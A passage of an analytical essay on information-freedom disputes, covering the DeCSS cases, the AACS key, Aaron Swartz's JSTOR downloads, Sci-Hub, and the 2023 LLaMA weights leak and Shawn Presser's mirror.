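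At trial the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that anyone had used DeCSS to decrypt a film and then sent it over the internet. Their expert showed it could be done by decrypting *Sleepless in Seattle* in under an hour, compressing it with free software, and swapping it for a pirated copy of *The Matrix* with someone he met in a chat room. The exchange took about six hours. Kaplan compared publishing DeCSS to printing the combination of a bank vault in a national newspaper, since the bank has to change the lock even if nobody opens the vault. In August 2000 he permanently barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

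Kaplan described the defendants as followers of a movement whose members think information should be free "to anyone clever enough to break into" the systems that hold it, but Corley's own defence rested on journalism, free speech and fair use. Kaplan also noted that *2600* copyrighted its magazine and website, and that the defendants had at first promoted DeCSS as a way to get free movies. Corley may have believed in free information, but the trial record gives stronger evidence that he objected to this law and this injunction.

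### Code as speech

The constitutional defence started from the fact that programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that a decryption method can be written in English, in source code, or in the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Each version expresses the same idea, although fewer people can read the last. The defence argued that if the First Amendment protects the English version, it should protect the others too. If a ban on code is therefore a ban on ideas, the government has to show that the ban serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test that few laws pass.

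Kaplan agreed that code expresses ideas and that the First Amendment covers it. But code also makes a machine do something, and he found that Congress had banned programs like DeCSS for what they do, much as legislatures ban burglars' tools because of their use and not because of anything a collection of them might express. He therefore applied a more lenient test, under which a law must serve an important public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

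A serious objection is that code causes harm only through the choices of the people who run it, and the law usually punishes those people rather than the author. Kaplan took up a version of this point by the lawyer Lee Tien and answered it with an analogy from epidemiology. Officials can close a poisoned well that is making people ill, but finding the first case accomplishes little when a disease passes from person to person. A book pirate needed a printing press, which the authorities could find and shut down, but everyone who received DeCSS could pass on a perfect copy of both the program and the films. Kaplan reasoned that the law had to act against distribution because misuse would be nearly impossible to trace. He stressed that his holding was narrow and might not extend to other kinds of code.

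The appeals court affirmed the ruling in November 2001. It agreed that instructions are still speech when carrying them out requires a machine, just as a recipe is still speech when the cook needs an oven. But it likened DeCSS to a skeleton key and held that the government could regulate the code's ability to unlock DVDs, even if doing so incidentally restricted what the code communicates. According to LexPlug's summary, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, the ban was content-neutral, served a substantial interest in preventing piracy, and was narrow enough to be upheld. The court rejected the fair use complaint because a critic or teacher who wanted a clip could still film the screen.

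The code-is-speech argument is narrower than information-freedom ideology. It concerns limits on what a government may forbid people to publish, not whether companies should share their secrets. Someone could accept it and still think it reasonable for studios to use CSS. But it gave people with little interest in DVDs a reason to care about DeCSS.

### What Johansen wanted

Norway had no equivalent of the DMCA at the time, so prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into other people's letters and data. The Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, holding that people who buy a DVD are entitled to watch it in ways the producer did not intend. The court found no proof that Johansen or anyone else had used DeCSS on an illegally obtained film. It also held that making a tool with a lawful use was not a crime merely because others might misuse it. The appeal judgment, Borgarting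 Appellate Court's *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003), upheld the acquittal that December. EDRi's *Norway* (2004) reported that the prosecutors then dropped the case.

Johansen's stated aim was to help build a DVD player for Linux. Some good evidence supports this, though it concerns his collaborator, the nomad. On 12 September 1999, weeks before the release, the nomad sent his decryption code to Fawcus and wrote that he hoped it would contribute to a Linux player. Nobody had yet threatened to sue, so he had little reason to invent a respectable purpose. Johansen said he wrote a Windows program because Linux could not yet read the file system used on DVDs and he did not know Linux well.

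The evidence against Johansen is also substantial. As late as 26 October, nearly three weeks after releasing DeCSS, he had not installed Linux on any of his computers. He preferred another free operating system, FreeBSD. He wanted the program to be easy for "the average joe" to use. The Oslo first instance court could not see that any of his later improvements helped towards a Linux player. In one chat he looked forward to copying DVDs once the equipment got cheaper. In another he warned an outsider away from his chat channel with the words "we are criminals in there."

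The judges were wary of reading too much into teenage chat, and pointed out that Johansen and the nomad often discussed a rival program by a group called Drink or Die. That program failed on *The Matrix*, and Johansen's announcement mentioned that his worked. This looks much like the competition for prestige that Eve found among warez groups. After hearing Johansen testify, Kaplan similarly found that he saw cracking CSS as an end in itself and a way to show his talent, and doubted whether a Linux player had been among his purposes at all. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, however, wrote that the record suggested he was trying to build one. The judges in Oslo found it hard to reach any certain conclusion. They held only that the prosecution had not proved a purpose of helping piracy, and did not find that he acted for Linux.

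Johansen, the author of DeCSS, at first tried to withhold its source code from the programmers he said he wanted to help. On 6 October he uploaded it by mistake, took it down, and told the nomad he would try to get the people who had downloaded it to delete their copies. He wanted the source kept secret because it contained Xing's key, which he feared the industry would revoke. He was annoyed when an anonymous person posted the code to Livid on 25 October. The programmers got the source through that leak, and Johansen published it himself only later.

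Johansen's supporters gave a simpler account. On the day of the first acquittal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, said in *Norwegian Teenager Jon Johansen Acquitted in DVD Case* (2003) that he had used DeCSS to watch his own DVDs on his Linux computer. He could not have done so when he released the program, though he may have later. A CNN story, forwarded to a mailing list in Denker's *Jon Johansen acquitted* (2003), called him a symbol for hackers who saw such software as an act of "intellectual freedom." Johansen's own defence was more modest. According to SpaceDaily, he said he and his friends had wanted a Linux player for his own use. After the second acquittal, he planned to celebrate by watching a few DVDs "on unauthorized equipment."

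### Why removal produced more copies

The motives of the people who copied DeCSS in protest are easier to infer. Anyone who only wanted to copy films needed one working program and had no reason to publish another, but the protesters put the code into forms that were useless for copying films. The company Copyleft sold T-shirts with the source code printed on them. In 2001 the programmer Seth Schoen rewrote the decryption method as a poem of 465 haiku. Phil Carmody found a prime number that, written in binary, was a compressed copy of the source code, so that mathematicians would have their own reason to publish it. The online magazine *Pigdog Journal* released a harmless program that stripped style information from web pages, also named it DeCSS, and encouraged people to host it so that lawyers would waste their time on it.

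Touretzky had already made his case before the trial on a website, the Gallery of CSS Descramblers, which he built in response to the preliminary injunction. In a statement quoted by LinuxSecurity, he wrote that he created it to "point out the absurdity" of separating source code from other written expression. An archived copy, *dvd gallery*, includes the descrambling method in plain English and in a programming language he invented. No machine could run the second version, so it was presumably lawful speech, but he asked whether it would become illegal if someone else later wrote software to run it. The related *DeCSS in English* (2000) contains an English description generated automatically from C code, and the gallery also included a note about scripts that could turn such English back into a program. The film industry's trade association demanded that he remove DeCSS, according to Linux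 Today's *Wired: A Thorn in Hollywood's Side*.

The gallery is a good argument against drawing a sharp line between code and prose, but a court that accepted it could either permit the code or ban the English descriptions as well. Touretzky acknowledged at trial that his reasoning made the injunction either too broad or too narrow.

Each attempt to remove DeCSS gave people a new reason to copy it. People who had never heard of a file learn from a legal threat that it exists and that it matters. The threat also turns a dispute about copying films into one about censorship, which concerns many more people. Joining in takes little effort because the file is small, and it feels safer as more people do it, since the industry cannot sue everyone.

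Legal threats increase the number of copies online if each letter prompts, on average, more new copies than it removes. Suppose lawyers write to 100 sites that each host a copy, and half comply. If each letter prompts an average of 0.3 new copies, 80 sites host one afterward. If it prompts 0.8, 130 do, and a second round of letters at the same rates brings the total to 169.

These numbers are invented, and nobody measured the real ones for DeCSS. Hundreds of sites already carried the program in late 1999, before the lawsuit, so the injunction did not prompt all of the nearly five hundred links of July 2000. Some of those links may not have led to a working copy. But Corley's appeal for mirrors shows that at least part of the growth was deliberate.

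The mirrors did not help him in court. He argued that an injunction was pointless because DeCSS was already everywhere, and Kaplan replied that accepting this argument would reward defendants for recruiting others to break the law. A person about to set fire to a pasture, he wrote, cannot excuse himself by pointing to a wildfire coming the other way. Wide copying did matter in California, where the DVD Copy Control Association sued Andrew Bunner for spreading a trade secret, because copying can destroy the secrecy that trade secret protection depends on. In 2004 an appeals court threw out the injunction against Bunner because there was too little evidence that CSS was still a trade secret when the trial court issued the order.

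The same thing happened faster in 2007 with AACS, the copy protection on the high-definition discs that followed DVD. That April, its licensing body sent letters to websites publishing a 16-byte key for decrypting the discs. On 1 May the news site Digg, where readers voted stories up or down, began deleting posts that contained the key. Users responded by filling the front page with it, and by that evening Digg's founder had given in and posted the key himself. A Google search for the key returned about 9,400 pages on the afternoon of 1 May and almost 300,000 the next morning.

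The AACS key was even easier to copy than DeCSS because it fitted on one line. John Marcotte designed a "Free Speech Flag" with five coloured stripes, each encoding three bytes of the key, and wrote the last byte in the corner. People could fly the flag without any interest in decrypting a film. Model weights are far too large to fit on a flag, but people who mirrored LLaMA in 2023 could likewise make it harder to remove by adding another copy. The AACS licensing body stopped the old key from working on newly made discs, but the key still worked on discs already sold, and a replacement was online before the end of May.

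## Aaron Swartz and free access as a duty

The people who mirrored DeCSS mostly defended a right to publish it. In July 2008 the American programmer and activist Aaron Swartz signed the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, which makes a stronger claim, that people with access to knowledge have a duty to share it with everyone else. The manifesto is less than two pages long. Swartz was 21 and had worked on technical standards for the web as a teenager. He had also made a fortune when the publisher Condé Nast bought Reddit, a site he had helped to build. Prosecutors later used the manifesto to explain why he had downloaded nearly five million journal articles, and many of his admirers have also read it as an explanation.

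### From permission to duty

Swartz signed the manifesto alone but apparently wrote it with others. They complain that a handful of companies are digitising the world's scientific and cultural heritage and locking it up. The open access movement persuades scholars to put their papers online, but that helps only with future work. Everything publishers already own would stay behind a paywall, which the manifesto calls "too high a price to pay."

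The "Guerilla Open Access Manifesto" then addresses "students, librarians, scientists," whose institutions pay for subscriptions. It argues that they have a privilege while the rest of the world is locked out, and that they cannot morally keep it for themselves: "You have a duty to share it with the world." Many already share quietly, by lending a colleague a password or sending a friend a paper. The manifesto calls on them to do it openly and on a much larger scale. It argues that the laws against this are unjust and that breaking them is civil disobedience.

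Inequality turns the permission to share into a duty. If copying a paper costs nothing and hurts nobody, that shows only that you may share it. But a researcher at a rich university can read the paper and one in a poor country cannot, and neither has done anything to deserve the difference. Keeping the paper to yourself then looks more like hoarding. Stallman asked programmers to share their own software, but the manifesto gives readers a duty to share other people's work.

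The manifesto is meant to persuade insiders, who already have a valid login. It also mentions people without access "climbing over fences" to get at papers, but they need no persuading. An employee or early-access tester at an AI company is in much the same position as these insiders.

Their access comes with conditions, however, and the manifesto contains little about people who agreed to them or about risk, though a librarian who uploads a journal archive could lose her job. The claim that older work is lost was also exaggerated. London Review of Books' *The Boy Who Could Change the World* notes that JSTOR, the journal archive Swartz later copied, had been free to institutions in Africa since 2006.

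The case for sharing academic papers is unusually strong because their authors earn no royalties. Peters (2016) adds in *An honest thief* that editors and reviewers also work unpaid, and that governments often fund the research. Little of this applies to a novel or to an AI model whose developer paid to train it.

The manifesto ends by urging readers to add out-of-copyright works to the public archive, buy secret databases and put them on the web, and upload scientific journals to file-sharing networks. The first is legal, and the second may be, depending on the database and the terms of sale. The third would usually infringe copyright.

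### The court records

Two months after signing the manifesto, Swartz copied court records in bulk from PACER, the US courts' online archive. The records carry no copyright, but PACER charged for them by the page. In 2008 the courts were trying out free access at selected libraries, and Carl Malamud, an open-government campaigner, urged people to download as much as they could while it lasted. According to a profile in Slate (2013), Swartz went to a library in Chicago and installed a script that downloaded a new document every three seconds. He had 19,856,160 pages by the time the library shut him down, and he gave them to Malamud's website. At 10 cents a page, the price by 2013, they would have cost almost $2 million.

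The FBI investigated and brought no charges. After Swartz's death, MIT commissioned a review of its own part in his later case. That review, *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013), describes how he and Malamud then searched the court records for personal details that the courts should have blacked out. They found the names of children and informants, medical records, and tens of thousands of social security numbers. They alerted 31 district courts, and the federal judiciary eventually changed its privacy rules. Bulk access had exposed a failure that the courts had missed, and it showed that a collection can be entirely public in law and still contain information that would hurt people if it spread.

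### The JSTOR downloads

JSTOR is a non-profit that scans academic journals and charges universities for access, in some cases more than $50,000 a year. Swartz was then a fellow at Harvard, which gave him access for his research. He nonetheless bought a laptop on 24 September 2010, took it to MIT, and registered it on the network as a guest named Gary Host, with "ghost laptop" as the computer's name. MIT let guests use JSTOR, but JSTOR's terms prohibited automated downloading. His script started new sessions over and over, which got round the limit on how many articles a user could take in one session. Abelson and colleagues give these figures for the three rounds of downloading:

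| Dates | Articles | What JSTOR and MIT did |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September 2010 | More than 450,000 | JSTOR blocked part of MIT's network, and MIT barred the laptop |
| 9 October 2010 | About 8,000 | JSTOR cut off the whole of MIT for three days |
| Late November 2010 to 6 January 2011 | More than 4.3 million | JSTOR noticed on 26 December, and MIT traced the laptop on 4 January |

Swartz downloaded about 4.8 million articles in total, or 80 percent of JSTOR's database. The first two rounds of downloading overloaded JSTOR's servers, and in October its engineers feared that the service might fail worldwide. For the third, Swartz slowed the script down and wired the laptop directly into the network in a basement closet, where he hid it under a cardboard box. After an MIT engineer found it, police had a camera installed. Swartz came back for the laptop on 6 January, holding a bicycle helmet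 in front of his face, and police arrested him that afternoon.

JSTOR's main worry was that the articles would end up online and that publishers would stop trusting it. In June 2011 it settled with Swartz. He certified that he had made no copies, his lawyers delivered the only disk to the prosecutors, and he paid $26,500, nearly all of it for legal costs. JSTOR then told the prosecutors that it preferred they not bring charges. MIT stayed neutral, although it told them it was not seeking punishment.

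A federal grand jury indicted him the next month on four felony counts, one of wire fraud and three under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. The Department of Justice's *Alleged Hacker Charged With Stealing Over Four Million Documents From MIT Network* (2011) gave the maximum penalty as 35 years in prison and a $1 million fine. It quoted US Attorney Carmen Ortiz as saying that "stealing is stealing" and that the victim suffers equally whether the thief sells the goods or gives them away. But the London Review of Books pointed out that the indictment did not charge him with theft or copyright infringement.

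In September 2012 a second grand jury raised the counts to 13, mainly by splitting up events that the first indictment had grouped together. The theoretical maximum sentence rose to 95 years in prison and a $3 million fine. Abelson and colleagues calculate that a conviction at trial would realistically have meant about seven years under the sentencing guidelines. Prosecutors offered Swartz plea deals with much shorter terms. They recalled their first offer as three months in prison, while his lawyer at the time remembered 13 months. Every deal required him to plead guilty to a felony, and none guaranteed he would avoid prison. He died by suicide on 11 January 2013, aged 26, before the case came to trial.

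### What he meant to do with the articles

The *Superseding Indictment* (2012) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts states in a single sentence, without citing evidence, that Swartz meant to distribute the articles "through one or more file-sharing sites." Prosecutors pointed to the manifesto in a later filing. Salon's *Aaron Swartz prosecution weighed his politics* (2013) reported that a Justice Department official had told congressional staff that the manifesto played a role in the case. Officials thought the manifesto showed malicious intent, according to a Huffington Post story quoted by the blog emptywheel. Next TV's *DOJ* reported that the department denied that Swartz's views on copyright had motivated the prosecution.

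The prosecutors seem to have learned of the manifesto late. Quinn Norton, a journalist and Swartz's former girlfriend, believed she was the first to tell them about it, roughly four months into the investigation. In her account, quoted in emptywheel's *Quinn Norton's Testimony*, they asked why Swartz would do such a thing, and she mentioned the manifesto while trying to think of an answer. If she is right, the manifesto gave them a motive for a case they were already building.

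There was other evidence that he meant to publish. Peters reports that in September 2010 Swartz attended a conference in Budapest and had dinner with activists who had tried to open JSTOR to the public with money from the financier George Soros. They had given up because the rights would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The conference ended on 22 September, and the downloads began three days later. A year earlier Swartz had argued on his blog that people should break the law if that would help the world's poorest, and had praised friends who stole food and showers at MIT so they could give away what they saved. The script also worked through the whole archive in order, regardless of subject. Peters thinks the downloads came straight from the manifesto's "playbook," though he concedes that the dinner may have been unrelated.

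Swartz's friends and family all denied that he had planned to publish the articles. Their best alternative explanation was based on an earlier research project. In about 2008 he had helped a Stanford law student, Shireen Barday, download almost 450,000 articles from the legal database Westlaw. A script then extracted the funding sources from the footnotes, and Barday published a study of who was paying for legal research. At Harvard Swartz was studying how money corrupts institutions, so he might have planned something similar with JSTOR, perhaps to show how much of its contents public money had paid for. But JSTOR ran a service for researchers who wanted bulk data, which could have supplied some of what he needed. A researcher also would not normally hide a laptop in a closet, though Swartz knew that JSTOR kept blocking him, and he had already attracted the FBI's attention once.

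Other friends doubted that Swartz had any settled plan. Norton told the MIT panel that he "liked to collect data sets." Ben Wikler suggested that Swartz had found a way to get the articles and would decide later what to do with them. Malamud was sure that Swartz would not have released anything without a great deal of analysis first, which is roughly how the two had treated the court records.

There are also reasons to be cautious about reading the manifesto as a plan. It was two years old by the time of the downloads. Norton did the final edit and told the panel she did not know who had written which part, so the sentence about file-sharing networks may not be Swartz's. (A reader who commented on emptywheel's post thought Norton was protecting him, and quoted a tribute that credited him alone. The tribute came from EIFL, the library organisation that hosted the retreat in Italy where he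 signed the manifesto.) By 2010 he was also spending much of his time on electoral politics and the issue of corruption. But Slate describes him as an ardent copyright reformer to the end of his life, and he did put his name to the text.

Swartz published none of the articles, but that is only limited evidence that he didn't intend to. Police arrested him on the day he collected the laptop, and anyone facing a federal investigation has good reason not to upload the evidence. He had held the 450,000 articles from September for more than three months before his arrest without releasing any, but he could have been waiting for the full set. His two earlier bulk downloads are mixed evidence of his intent. He gave away the court records, which anyone could lawfully publish, but used the Westlaw articles only for research. JSTOR's articles were more like Westlaw's, since most were under copyright.

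Abelson and colleagues treat Swartz's intention as an open question, and the evidence supports them. The manifesto makes it likely that he at least considered publishing the archive, but nothing shows that he had decided to. Whatever he meant to do with the articles, he very likely took them because he believed that people should be able to read them. Even the research project that his friends described would probably have served open access, by showing that the public was paying twice for the same work.

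Some of Swartz's admirers have unintentionally supported the prosecutors' side of the question. Vice's *Aaron Swartz's 'Guerilla Open Access Manifesto' Is More Important Than Ever* says he acted out of civil disobedience when he "unleashed the JSTOR database," but he never released it. WBUR's *Aaron Swartz And The Open Access Movement* (2013) reported that many academics paid tribute to him in the days after his death by posting their own papers online.

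### Sci-Hub

Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, did what prosecutors accused Swartz of planning. She launched Sci-Hub in 2011, and the site now offers more than 74 million articles, according to Wikipedia's entry on the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*. It fetches papers using the logins of people at subscribing universities. Elbakyan has said that many of them donated their passwords, which would be almost exactly what the manifesto calls for. Publishers accuse the site of obtaining other passwords by fraud.

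In 2015 Elbakyan explained why she pirated papers in a letter to the New York judge hearing a suit by the publisher Elsevier. She wrote that as a student she had needed papers for a research project, but her university had no access to them. They were about $32 each, and she could not afford the dozens or hundreds a researcher has to skim, so she pirated them. She then began finding papers for other people on a Russian-language forum, and Sci-Hub automated the work. She added that Elsevier did not pay the researchers who wrote the papers. In 2017 the court ordered Sci-Hub and other defendants to pay Elsevier $15 million, but the site stayed online.

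Wikipedia describes her as furthering Swartz's mission, but in the letter she says she began because she needed papers, worked out how to get them, and found that thousands of others had the same problem. She also objects on principle that Elsevier charges for work it did not pay for, but she had a practical need that Swartz, with his Harvard login, did not. She was one of the people the manifesto describes as locked out. Unlike Swartz, she published the papers and defended this under her own name, so nobody has to infer her intent.

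### Swartz in arguments about AI

Writers have since invoked Swartz in disputes with technology companies. A January 2023 article, summarised in the Open Access Tracking Project's *Aaron Swartz and His Legacy of Internet Activism* (2023), urged readers to adopt the manifesto against "Big Tech-Big Government." It named Sci-Hub and the pirate library LibGen as examples of what to build. LibGen was also one of the sources of Anthropic's pirated books.

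In early 2025, court filings showed that Meta had used file-sharing software to download pirated books for AI training, and many people online compared the company's treatment with Swartz's. J. B. Branch and the security researcher Bruce Schneier made the comparison at length in a January 2026 essay, *AI and the Corporate Capture of Knowledge*. They also assume that Swartz intended to make the articles public. They complain that the government threatened him with decades in prison, while AI companies that copied far more have faced lawsuits they can afford to settle.

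Swartz and the AI companies have been treated differently partly because the accusations against them differ. Prosecutors accused Swartz of getting into computers without permission, while authors have mostly sued AI companies for copyright infringement. The comparison could also support opposite conclusions, either that the government should punish the companies more severely or that it should never have prosecuted Swartz.

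Copyright owners can take a consistent position on Swartz and AI companies by calling the copying in both cases theft. In 2011 the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published a post on the Swartz case that Techdirt's *Copyright Alliance Takes On The Aaron Swartz Case* (2011) mocked for equating copying with stealing. In September 2026 its chief executive, Kupferschmid, made the same charge against AI companies, warning in *AI's Piracy Problem* (2026) that nobody can build an empire on "stolen goods."

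Admirers of Swartz who condemn the AI companies need another way to distinguish his copying from theirs, and the manifesto suggests one. It opposes the "private theft of public culture," meaning locking up work that should belong to everyone. By that standard, a company may copy every book in the world but does wrong if it keeps the resulting model to itself. A believer could conclude that anyone with access to the weights has a duty to share them, just as a student with a JSTOR login has a duty to share papers. But a published paper has already had thousands of readers, so a wider audience is unlikely to make it dangerous. Someone who releases a model's weights for the first time has much less evidence that wider access is safe.

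## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Swartz's manifesto addressed people who already had a login. Meta gave outside researchers similar access to LLaMA in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first public leak of a proprietary AI model from a major technology company.

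A 4chan user called llamanon released the LLaMA weights and left no known explanation. Shawn Presser, a research scientist who wanted individual hackers to have the same tools as professionals, found the files afterwards, set up a fast mirror and explained his reasons at length.

### How the weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February. It made the code that runs the model available to anyone under the GPL but gave out the weights case by case. Applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories filled in a Google form and agreed to a noncommercial licence, and Meta sent those it approved a download link.

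Meta's reasons for sharing LLaMA with researchers would have pleased most advocates of free information. In a blog post quoted in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the company complained that few researchers had full access to large language models, and that this held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. But Meta wanted to choose who got the model, and it may not have chosen very carefully. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* relayed Reddit comments that the company had granted access without much questioning. These comments are weak evidence, since people who got access easily couldn't know how many others Meta had turned away.

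According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, llamanon posted the weights at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March. The post appeared in AI Chatbot General, a long-running thread where people tried out role-play with the latest chatbots. The Verge and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday 3 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday in Europe and America at that hour. The Analytics India Magazine date is probably right, since that account gives an hour, and the link probably spread more widely the next day.

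llamanon used a torrent, which lets people download a large file in pieces from one another. Anyone who has the whole file can "seed" it, meaning that they leave their computer on to supply others. There is no central copy to delete.

Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's official GitHub page for LLaMA. They did this through a pull request, a change that anyone can suggest to a public project and that its owner can accept or reject. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently," and Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application form. This joke is the closest thing to a public justification from the first days of the leak.

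The leaker may not have made the joke. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* attributes the pull request to the leaker, but it also wrongly credits the leaker with Meta's own description of the code. The GitHub account that submitted the request had a different username from llamanon, but that is weak evidence either way.

The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the version Meta had distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

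### What could have identified the leaker

Analytics India Magazine reported that llamanon had made a serious mistake by leaving in a unique identifier code that Meta had put in the model to catch leakers. Presser gave a different account in an interview with The Verge on 6 March, saying that the torrent included the personal download link Meta had sent to whoever leaked the files. He later published the whole exchange under his username, shawwn (2023).

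Both accounts probably describe the same thing. A link that Meta generated for one applicant would contain a code unique to that applicant, and a reporter who heard about the code second hand could easily have reported that it was in the model. Presser's account is better evidence because he used the link, which he found in a script bundled with the torrent, to download the files from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second.

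A hidden mark in the weights would have been more dangerous for the leaker, because deleting a script would not remove it. Di Ferrante's comparison is evidence against such a mark, since the leaked weights should not have matched an official copy if Meta had marked each recipient's copy differently. However, The Verge does not explain how closely he checked.

Presser didn't think the leaker worked for Meta, and he expected the company to find the leaker by looking up the link in its records. His guess about how Meta kept those records is reasonable. But a match would identify only the person who received the link, who might have been llamanon or might have passed the files to llamanon in confidence. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from, and none of the news reports named a suspect.

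### What llamanon left behind

No copy of the original 4chan thread has turned up, although one may survive in an archive. The news reports that describe the post don't quote any reason it gave for the leak.

The best remaining evidence is *LLaMA INT8 Inference guide*, a how-to page that went online on 4 March, signed "llamanon". Anyone could have used that name. The guide explains to ordinary members of the chatbot thread how to run LLaMA on a home computer by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which roughly halves the memory the model needs. The writer asks readers to download and seed all the weights if they can. The writer also hates one of the installation tools but uses it because Meta recommends it. The guide does not mention free information, the public, or Meta's decision to restrict the model.

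If the page is genuine, llamanon wanted the model to spread and wanted the people in one thread to be able to use it. They were there to role-play with chatbots, and if they ran a model on their own computers, no company would watch or filter what they typed. That would be reason enough to leak it, but this is an outsider's guess. The request to seed would fit a belief in free information equally well, and such requests are also customary among torrent users.

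Other people soon offered more idealistic reasons. Di Ferrante told The Verge that open models were a net good because they stop OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only companies able to offer such systems. This was his own reason for welcoming open models, and llamanon may never have considered it.

Not all supporters of open models welcomed the leak. Stella Biderman, who directed EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of a release made in good faith would "make it harder for people to release things." EleutherAI, which Presser had helped to start, is a non-profit laboratory that trains language models and gives them away.

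### Meta's response

Meta didn't deny the leak. In a statement that Vice printed in full, the company conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

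Meta tried to remove copies of LLaMA. Under the DMCA, the law that the studios had used against DeCSS, websites that host users' files can avoid liability for copyright infringement if they act promptly on takedown notices. In the first days after the leak, Meta demanded the removal of a repository containing LLaMA. Vice reported that the repository was on GitHub, but Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is more likely because its chief executive publicised the notice and warned users not to upload the weights.

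On 20 March a contractor sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) to GitHub, targeting Presser's repository, llama-dl. The notice alleged that most of the repository's forks (other users' copies of it) also infringed, so GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories. Users had made the forks in little more than two weeks, before the notice arrived, so they were not reacting to it, whereas people had reacted to the letters about DeCSS.

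llama-dl contained a script for downloading the weights, and the weights themselves were elsewhere. Taking down the script made LLaMA slightly harder to get but did nothing to the torrent. Meta's notice allowed for this by complaining of sites "hosting and/or facilitating" downloads, much as the studios had pursued Corley for his links as well as his copy of DeCSS.

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley blamed Meta more than the leaker. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June (US Senate, 2023), they wrote that the company should have known LLaMA would spread, and they put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what it had done to keep the weights from getting out, and what takedown notices it had sent since.

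The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers. Outsiders would then have had no file to leak, but some of the research Meta wanted would have been impossible. The letter acknowledges that having the full model permits testing that closed systems do not. The letter puts "leak" in quotation marks, and Meta may well have been careless, but that does not mean it agreed to the release. Six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for nearly anyone who accepted its licence.

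### Presser's mirror

Presser wanted to try LLaMA. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours to download, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found the leaker's link. He was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. He then posted the link on Twitter as a "secret cheat code."

Using the link meant taking files from Meta's servers using permission granted to somebody else. In the note he posted with the script, shawwn admitted that this might technically be illegal. But he thought Meta would damage its reputation among researchers if it went after people for using something it had advertised as open source.

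Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser replied to someone on Twitter that he was just happy to have helped a few people. He told The Verge that he then realised, at a party with friends at about two in the morning, that he "didn't have to accept defeat."

The main obstacle was the cost of bandwidth. Hosting companies usually charge for each gigabyte they send, so distributing a popular file of LLaMA's size can cost thousands of dollars. Presser had faced this problem when he tried to distribute a version of GPT-2 for a chess project. He knew that the internet company Cloudflare now offered storage with no charge for outgoing data, and he found the idea of pulling it off "too enticing." He had the mirror working 90 minutes later.

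Impatience explains why Presser used the link but not why he created the mirror, since he already had the model by then. In his account of the mirror, he describes a technical challenge and a refusal to be beaten. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed thousands of people had downloaded LLaMA because of it, which he found "very gratifying." When The Verge asked about his other projects, he said he was mostly happy to do things that get around on Twitter and have a real effect on people. Members of the warez groups Eve studied also competed to distribute files quickly, but they hid from outsiders, while Presser used his own name and wanted everyone to have the file.

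Presser held the ideology too. He called it very fortunate for the world that Meta had sent a link to somebody willing to leak the model, and he looked forward to chatbots that would be "all yours, rather than one company's." He had acted on similar views before, when he created Books3, a large collection of pirated books for training language models. Meta used Books3 to train LLaMA, so Presser had gathered some of the training data for the model he later mirrored. He did not claim a share in the model on that basis when he spoke to The Verge, and mentioned Books3 only to explain how hard it was for volunteers to build such models on their own.

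When The Verge asked him whether the leak was dangerous or possibly beneficial, he gave his best-known estimate, that the gains would outweigh the harm "by at least 10 to 1, if not a hundred or a thousand." He reasoned that misusing a language model takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. He also gave a serious counterexample, that an automated fraudster could telephone people's grandmothers without a break, while a human one can make only so many calls in a day. But he thought AI would turn out like the telephone and the internet, which criminals also use and few people would give up. Among the benefits, he imagined a patient expert tutor for every child.

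The ratio is a guess about language models in general, and most of their benefits and harms would have come without LLaMA. Presser did not estimate how much risk or benefit this release added, let alone how much a mirror added when the model was already available by torrent.

He also changed his view of LLaMA without changing his conclusion. In his note he doubted that the model was as good as OpenAI's and predicted that it would do no widespread harm. By 6 March he had found that the code Meta supplied used poor settings, with nothing to discourage the model from repeating itself, for example. After fixing the settings, he thought LLaMA came very close to GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier large model, and called it "something incredible." He had put up the mirror before he knew how capable the model was, and this discovery weakened his earlier reason for thinking the leak harmless.

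### The counter-notice

A user who thinks a takedown notice is mistaken can send the website a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the company then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

GitHub hosts a draft counter-notice for llama-dl dated 31 March 2023. The draft follows an instruction to write a reply to Meta "on the basis that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable," and looks like a chatbot's answer to it. The spaces for a name, address and signature are blank, so the draft itself is not evidence that anyone sent it.

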